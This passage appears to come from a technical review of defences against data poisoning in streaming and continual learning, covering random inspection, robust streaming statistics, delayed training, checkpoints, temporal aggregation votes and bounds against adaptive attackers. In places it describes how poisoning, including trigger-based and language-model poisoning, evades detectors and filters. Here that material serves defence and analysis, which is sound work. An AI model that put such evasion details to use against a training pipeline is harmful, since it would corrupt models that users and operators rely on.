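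| Streaming random patches | 93.6 / 28.6 / 5.5 | 11.2 / 15.3 / 90.6 |

With no attacker, the defence severely degraded four of the five learners. At 40% poisoning, it helped only leveraging bagging, and most of that learner's predictions were still wrong.

Streaming random patches scored 90.6% with every label flipped, the best result under label flipping, probably because of how the procedure makes its "poisoned" copy of the data. It flips each label, and with only two classes, this restores the true labels when the attacker has already flipped them all. On a clean stream, the same step adds only wrong labels, and this learner scored 11.2%.

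The recurring figures of 94.2% and 5.8% are also suspicious. *A Lightweight Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for IoT Data Streams* (Yang and Shami, 2021) describes the same dataset as having two classes, split 94% to 6%. A learner that gives every sample the more common label would therefore be right about 94% of the time, and one that always gives the rarer label about 6%. The reported precision and F1-scores fit a learner that gives every sample the same label, if the scores are weighted by class size. Always giving the more common label yields an F1-score of 0.914, which is better than the 0.904 that the study highlights as its best result against label flipping.

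Yang and Shami got more than 99% accuracy with adaptive random forest and streaming random patches on a reduced version of the dataset, so the task is learnable. But several learners in the 2026 study seem to have learned almost nothing even before the poisoning began.

The second attack adds random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range and keeps the labels correct. It did little damage to most undefended learners. The exception was leveraging bagging, whose accuracy fell to 60.7% when the attacker altered 40% of the samples. The defence raised this to 90.4%, the clearest benefit in the study. When the attacker altered every sample, however, the same learner had a slightly higher F1-score without the defence (0.937) than with it (0.933). The defence also cut the plain Hoeffding tree's accuracy on clean data from 94.2% to 68.6%. These results need repetition, since *Online AutoML* leaves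 repeated runs and significance tests to future work.

In the study, alarms for concept drift were also unreliable signs of poisoning. Three of the undefended learners each raised 13 alarms on a clean stream. No alarm coincided with a flipped label, and only one of the 24 alarms from leveraging bagging under noise coincided with an altered sample.

The study's title calls its defence "cost-utility", a term that goes back to Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), where it refers to the attacker's costs, not computing costs. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* considers attackers who alter inputs to a finished model. Utility is what the attacker gains from a successful deception minus the cost of changing each feature. A fraudster might spend more to get a $2,000 payment past a detector than a $200 one, so the defender trains against the changes that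 would be worth paying for. The procedure in *Online AutoML* does not assign a cost to either attack.

It also reports no running times, though training on a copy of every batch doubles the training data. Other tests give baseline speeds. In *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift*, Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda (2025) tested their learners on each sample and then trained them on it. Adaptive random forest processed 10.9 megabits of traffic per second and a Hoeffding adaptive tree processed 17.0. Doubling the training work could cut those rates by up to half. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer that Yang and Shami used to represent a real device, adaptive random forest took 5.9 milliseconds per prediction and streaming random patches took 67.8. The latter could classify about 15 samples a second, not counting time for the extra training.

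## Cheaper checks and guarantees for data streams

Adversarial training and sample correction both fell behind the simulated CIFAR-10 stream when it delivered 1,000 samples a second. A defender who can't examine every sample can examine a random few, keep compact statistics about the stream, or hold new data back while slower checks run. For some simple models, researchers have proved limits on the harm an attacker can do as learning continues.

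### Checking a random few

Suppose a defender inspects each sample with probability q, and the detector catches a share t of the poisoned samples it inspects. The defender then catches any one poisoned sample with probability qt, and catches at least one of k with probability

1 − (1 − qt)^k

If q is 5% and t is 60%, qt is 3%. The defender then has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 poisoned samples, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The chance is above 99.9% for the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, but 46% for the twenty images of the Checkerboard attack.

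Inspecting samples at random makes computationally heavy checks practical. Testing one sample's effect on a neural network, as RONI does for spam filters, takes about 53 forward passes, compared with three for training on the sample. Testing a random 5% of samples adds an average of only 2.7 forward passes per sample in the stream.

Catching one poisoned sample alerts the defender to the attack but doesn't remove the other samples. On average, the defender catches three out of 100 poisoned samples, and the model trains on the other 97. The defender still has to find those, perhaps by checking what else came from the same account, or undo the training that used them.

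Most alarms will also be false. A service that receives a million samples a day would inspect 50,000 of them. If 0.1% of the stream is poisoned and the detector wrongly flags 5.6% of clean samples, it raises about 2,800 false alarms and 30 correct ones. At ten seconds per alarm, one person could review them all in a working day. Checking every sample at the same false-positive rate would require about twenty reviewers.

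The formula assumes that the detector has the same independent chance of catching each poisoned sample, but an attacker who knows the detector can design all of them to evade it. If that lowers t to 1%, the chance of catching any of the 100 falls to 5%. The defender also has to choose which samples to inspect unpredictably, or the attacker will poison only those that go unchecked. In accumulative poisoning, the trigger batch can be clean, so inspection can succeed only in the phase before it.

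### Statistics that resist outliers

A detector needs an estimate of where clean data lie, but a stream may be too long to store. A running average takes almost no memory, but if 5% of the samples are at 1,000 and the rest at 0, it ends up at 50. Taking the median of each feature separately works better, but an attacker who poisons 5% of the samples can still shift each median by about 0.066 standard deviations if clean values follow a bell curve. Across 512 features, those shifts combine to 1.5 standard deviations.

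Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe a method that reads the stream once and whose error does not grow with the number of features. In outline, the learner does the following:

1. Estimate the directions in which the incoming data vary most.
2. If the variance there is no larger than clean data would produce, accept the average.
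3. Otherwise, outliers must be inflating the variance, so build a filter that removes or down-weights samples far out along a chosen direction v.
4. Pass new samples through all the filters built so far, and repeat.

The learner stores the filters instead of the data. A simple filter is a direction and a cut-off, which takes d + 1 numbers for d features. Earlier methods could need about d filters, and so about d² numbers. The new method needs far fewer filters because it mixes several leading directions at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to hide poison at right angles to the direction being checked. The total count of numbers it stores is d multiplied by a power of a logarithm.

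However, it needs a lot of data. Let d be the number of features and ε the poisoned share. If clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, about d²/ε samples give an error proportional to √ε. If the variance is exactly 1 in every direction and extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve, about d²/ε² samples give an error nearly proportional to ε. With 512 features and 5% poison, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the weaker guarantee needs 5.2 million samples and the stronger one 105 million. At 1,000 samples a second, the learner would need about an hour and a half for the weaker guarantee and 29 hours for the stronger one.

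The distribution of clean data and the network that computes the features both have to stay the same for all that time. The attacker may know the algorithm and choose the corrupted distribution accordingly, but the samples must then be drawn independently from that fixed distribution. The proof therefore doesn't cover attackers who watch the model and adjust their poison, or who save it for the right moment.

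Gaussian scores and whitening also need a covariance matrix, which is much harder to estimate robustly. For Gaussian data, the streaming method of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs memory for about d² numbers and about d⁴/ε² samples. With the same 512 features and 5% poison, that is 27 trillion samples, or roughly 870 years of the stream. These are theoretical guarantees and fewer samples may be enough in practice, but a defender who needs a covariance matrix is better off estimating it from a small trusted dataset.

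A single direction is easier to estimate. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for finding a direction in which clean data vary almost as much as in any other. The method stores about d/ε numbers instead of at least d²/ε². With 512 features (d) and 5% poison (ε), it stores about 10,000 numbers instead of 105 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A defender could use such directions to spot samples outside the usual variation of the data, as one of the filters tested by Koh and colleagues does. The method assumes that the clean data have an average of zero and few extreme values, and again that the attacker fixes the corrupted distribution in advance.

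*Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025) defines robust streaming as the study of streaming algorithms that provably work when an adaptive adversary generates the stream. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) gives theorems of this kind for approximating a large table of data by its main directions. These algorithms stop an attacker from making their summaries of the stream inaccurate, but they summarise everything that arrives, including poisoned data, so they don't protect against an attacker who fills the stream with bad data.

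### Holding data back

A service can hold each sample for a while before training on it, which gives checks more time instead of reducing the computation they need. The group detectors need this delay because they detect patterns across thousands of samples. A hold doesn't help if the machine is too slow to keep up with the stream.

A hold also makes random inspection more useful. Suppose one sample in a thousand is poisoned, or about 100 in every 100,000. If the service inspects random samples on arrival and trains on each sample only after another 100,000 have arrived, it has about a 95% chance of catching some of the poison before training on any of it. It can then examine or discard the whole queue. At a million samples a day, the hold lasts 2.4 hours. If only one sample in 100,000 is poisoned, the same protection requires a ten-day hold.

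Holding readings before learning from them keeps the model always out of date. Suppose the true reading in the one-number model rises by 0.01 with every sample. A learner with a learning rate of 0.1 lags behind it by about 0.1, and holding every reading for 1,000 steps adds 10 to that gap.

How much freshness matters depends on the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained classifiers to predict the category of HuffPost headlines, using either the latest month of data or several months. Overall accuracy was similar, at 54.1% with one month and 53.2% with twelve, but adding the older months lowered accuracy on world news from 59.0% to 25.6% and raised accuracy on travel from 52.3% to 62.3%. Some of this is probably due to changes in the website's categories, most of which were in use for only some of the months. The test measures the effect of adding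 old data, not of withholding new data, but it shows that average accuracy can hide a large drop in one subject when the data is less fresh.

Holding data also prevents an attacker from knowing exactly what state the model will be in when it trains on the poison. This probably helps only a little, because poison prepared on older copies of the network did nearly as much damage in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

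### Going back to an earlier model

If poison gets through, the operator can restore a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint of ResNet-18 takes about 45 megabytes, so hourly checkpoints for 30 days take 32 gigabytes. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, they would take about 23 terabytes. The operator can save space by keeping only checkpoints whose ages roughly double, at 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on. Eleven checkpoints then reach back six weeks, but the newest safe one may be twice as old as necessary.

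Restoring a checkpoint also erases what the model has learned from honest data since it was saved. If the service has kept those samples, it can train on them again without the suspicious ones. In the timings by Zhu and colleagues, an undefended learner handled 4,854 samples a second. If new samples arrive at 1,000 a second, that learner can also process 3,854 old ones a second, so it needs about 16 minutes to catch up after going back an hour. A learner that needs most of its capacity to keep up with the stream can't do this on the same machine.

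Deciding how far back to go is harder. A catch by random inspection helps somewhat, since with qt at 3% the first catch usually comes within 100 poisoned samples. To convert that count into hours, the operator has to guess how common poisoned samples are in the stream.

### Is it an attack or a change in the world?

Before restoring the model, the operator has to decide whether poisoning or concept drift caused the alarm, since both can produce identical updates. Suppose the readings in the one-number model jump from 0 to 10. Restoring θ = 0 leaves an error of 10 if the change is genuine, but continuing to update the model lets θ keep rising towards 10 if the jump is an attack.

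Waiting for more data doesn't necessarily settle the question. The limit that Hu and Duan proved for learners that penalise large updates rests on an example almost as simple as the one-number model. Each task shows the learner one noisy measurement of a fixed true value, and the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. The learner keeps a share c of its old estimate each time and takes the rest from the new measurement. Averaged over the noise, its error after T tasks is

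Δ + P × (starting error − Δ)

where P is the product of all the shares c. If P shrinks to zero, the learner forgets its starting point and ends up wrong by Δ. If P doesn't shrink to zero, the learner never quite gets rid of its starting error, even when nobody attacks. No choice of c avoids both problems.

The operator therefore needs information from outside the stream. A bank eventually learns which payments customers disputed, and a company can ask a few trusted users whether the world has changed. Until that evidence arrives, the operator can hold back the new data and keep the old model running. The model becomes less current, but the operator can still accept or reject the data later.

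### Limiting poison by time instead of number

The vote among separately trained models covers a fixed number of poisoned samples, which an attacker on a long stream eventually exceeds. Wang and Feizi limit the time an attack has been running instead, and let the attacker insert or remove any number of samples within it. They define two measures:

- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection.
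- Duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last.

Temporal aggregation trains a new model each month on the latest n months of data and lets the latest k models vote. Suppose n is 1, k is 24, and an attack began at most eight months ago. The 16 older models were trained on data from before the attack. If they vote 13 to 3 for one category, that category wins by at least 13 to 11, even if the attacker controls all eight newer models. If all 24 models agree, the result is guaranteed against attacks that began up to 12 months ago, provided that the original winner also wins ties.

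An attack of limited duration can come at any point in the two years, so the vote has to hold even if any block of consecutive models is lost. This is harder when each model trains on more months, because one poisoned month can then affect more models, up to twelve when n = 12.

The defence depends on attackers being unable to set timestamps. They may choose when to send their samples, or block a clean sample and resubmit it later, but they can't backdate poisoned ones. A service can satisfy this assumption by recording when it first received each sample, but may not if it trusts the date printed on a web page.

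Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 unpoisoned headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months. A frozen language model turned each headline into 768 features, and the monthly models were linear classifiers trained on those features. Models trained only on earlier months classified the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months. With n = 1 and k = 24, the predictions for a sizeable share of these headlines were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

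The method adds little computation for a service that already retrains every month. It trains one new classifier and reuses the other 23, and all 24 share the same features. The vote takes about 760,000 multiplications per headline, a tiny fraction of the language model's computation.

The guarantee also delays adaptation to genuine changes in the data. If poison from the last eight months can't alter an answer, legitimate data from those months can't either. Wang and Feizi found that adding older models to the vote lowered accuracy only mildly, but a spam filter that took a year to recognise a new kind of spam would be useless. Daily models would adapt within a couple of weeks, but an attacker would then need to keep poisoning the data for only that long.

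### A bound for an attacker who watches the model

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, object that temporal aggregation assumes an attacker who poisons a stored dataset all at once and can't respond to the model. This objection seems too strict. The proof for temporal aggregation allows any content in the poisoned months, so it should also cover an attacker who studies each new model, as long as the attack doesn't change the honest data. But temporal aggregation retrains at intervals, whereas Bose and colleagues study a learner that updates on every sample.

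Their attacker sees every state of the model. At each step, the attacker replaces the incoming sample with probability ε and may choose any replacement within a bounded region. The aim is to make the average loss over an unlimited time as high as possible. To limit that average, the defender chooses a function λ(θ) and calculates

the highest value, over all θ and permitted poison, of: loss at θ + expected change in λ after one update

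Over a long period, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed this highest value. Any suitable λ gives a valid bound, and the defender looks for the one that gives the lowest bound.

In the one-number model, let honest readings be 0, let the attacker replace one reading in ten on average with anything from −3 to 3, and measure the loss by θ². Take λ = 8θ². For a positive θ, the worst reading is 3, and the quantity in the formula becomes

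−0.52θ² + 0.432θ + 0.072

Its highest value is 0.16, at θ = 0.42. Negative values of θ give the same result with the signs reversed. So no attacker, even one who adapts to the model, can push the long-run average squared error above 0.16. An attacker who sends 3 every time reaches 0.13, so the bound is fairly tight.

Unlike the vote-margin and differential-privacy guarantees, this guarantee has no fixed limit on the number of poisoned samples. It does assume that poison makes up a limited share of the data and stays within a set region, which a filter could enforce. It also assumes that the distribution of clean data doesn't change.

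Bose and colleagues computed such bounds for linear classifiers on 30 features taken from a pretrained network, with 1% to 5% of the samples poisoned. The tasks included telling handwritten 1s from 7s and similar pairs from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights using other pairs of classes, so the defender didn't need data from the task in advance. Three kinds of attack always caused less loss than the bound allowed. They also tested linear models that predict how helpful or correct people will find a chatbot's answers. These models were much more vulnerable with some settings of the learning rate and penalty than with others.

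Their results on estimating an average of 20 features are harder to accept. They report that the defence, which adds random noise to every update, greatly reduced the error. But in their own formula noise can only raise the bound, and in the one-number model it would spread θ out without weakening the attacker's pull, so this result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

The method doesn't yet extend to deep networks, which Bose and colleagues leave to future work. A long-run average can also hide a short but serious failure. A model that is useless for one hour in every thousand loses only 0.1% of its average accuracy, but that may be the hour the attacker cares about.

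### Comparing consecutive updates

Hu and Duan study a learner that receives whole tasks in sequence, and they sort attacks by what a defence can guarantee.

| Poisoned tasks | Size of each attack | Consistent shift? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | None possible in general |
| A constant share | Grows with the number of tasks | Yes or no | None possible in general |
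| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Error shrinks to zero with task-to-task verification |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Error shrinks to zero, faster with a penalty suited to the attack |

Task-to-task verification compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. In the one-number model, with a learning rate of 0.1, the score is the size of

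latest update − 0.9 × previous update = 0.1 × (latest reading − previous reading)

The score does not depend on the current value of θ. After ten poisoned readings of 10, for example, the first honest 0 moves θ by −0.65 and the second by −0.59. The second update is exactly 0.9 times the first, so the score is zero, which shows that the two readings agree. For models with many parameters, the same calculation uses matrices that describe how strongly each task influences each parameter.

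When the score is unusually high, either of the last two tasks could be the poisoned one. The learner discards both and returns to the model it had before them, so it may lose a clean task along with the poisoned one. It has to store only a few recent models and those matrices. For a large network, it can approximate each matrix with one number per parameter.

Under this formula, the comparison can miss poisoned readings and flag genuine ones. Ten equally poisoned readings in a row raise the score at the start and end of the run, but not in between. A genuine jump from 0 to 10 raises the score as much as a poisoned one.

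The guarantee covers linear regression in which every task has the same true answer and the attacker changes only the labels. With K poisoned tasks among T, the squared error is at most proportional to K²/T. The detection limit has to grow with √T to avoid rejecting honest tasks, so each undetected attack can be about that large. The learner gives each task a weight of about 1/T, so K attacks can move the result by up to about K/√T, which gives K²/T when squared. Ten times as many tasks cut the bound to a tenth if the number of poisoned tasks stays the same, but the bound grows with the stream if a tenth of all tasks are poisoned.

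Giving every task equal weight also suits a drifting stream poorly, because after 1,000 tasks, a new one moves the model only about a thousandth of the way to the solution for that task alone.

Hu and Duan tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 tasks of 500 images, with ten poisoned tasks chosen at random. They flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five. The method detected every attack, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of a learner trained without attacks. But the CIFAR-100 attack added 10 to each of 768 features, which a simple norm limit would probably have caught, and random placement produces few long runs of poisoned tasks.

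A learner that stored and replayed five or ten old images per class did better under these occasional attacks than one that only penalised large updates. This supports the idea that replaying old data makes a learner less vulnerable over a sequence of tasks. However, when the attacker could add carefully chosen noise to every task, the replaying learner did worse.

Because the noise is constant, discarding suspicious tasks would leave nothing to learn from, so Hu and Duan strengthen the penalty in the directions where noise can move the model furthest. On CIFAR-100, this sped up learning and reduced the loss of accuracy. The proof that it improves on an ordinary penalty covers only the case where those directions stay the same over time.
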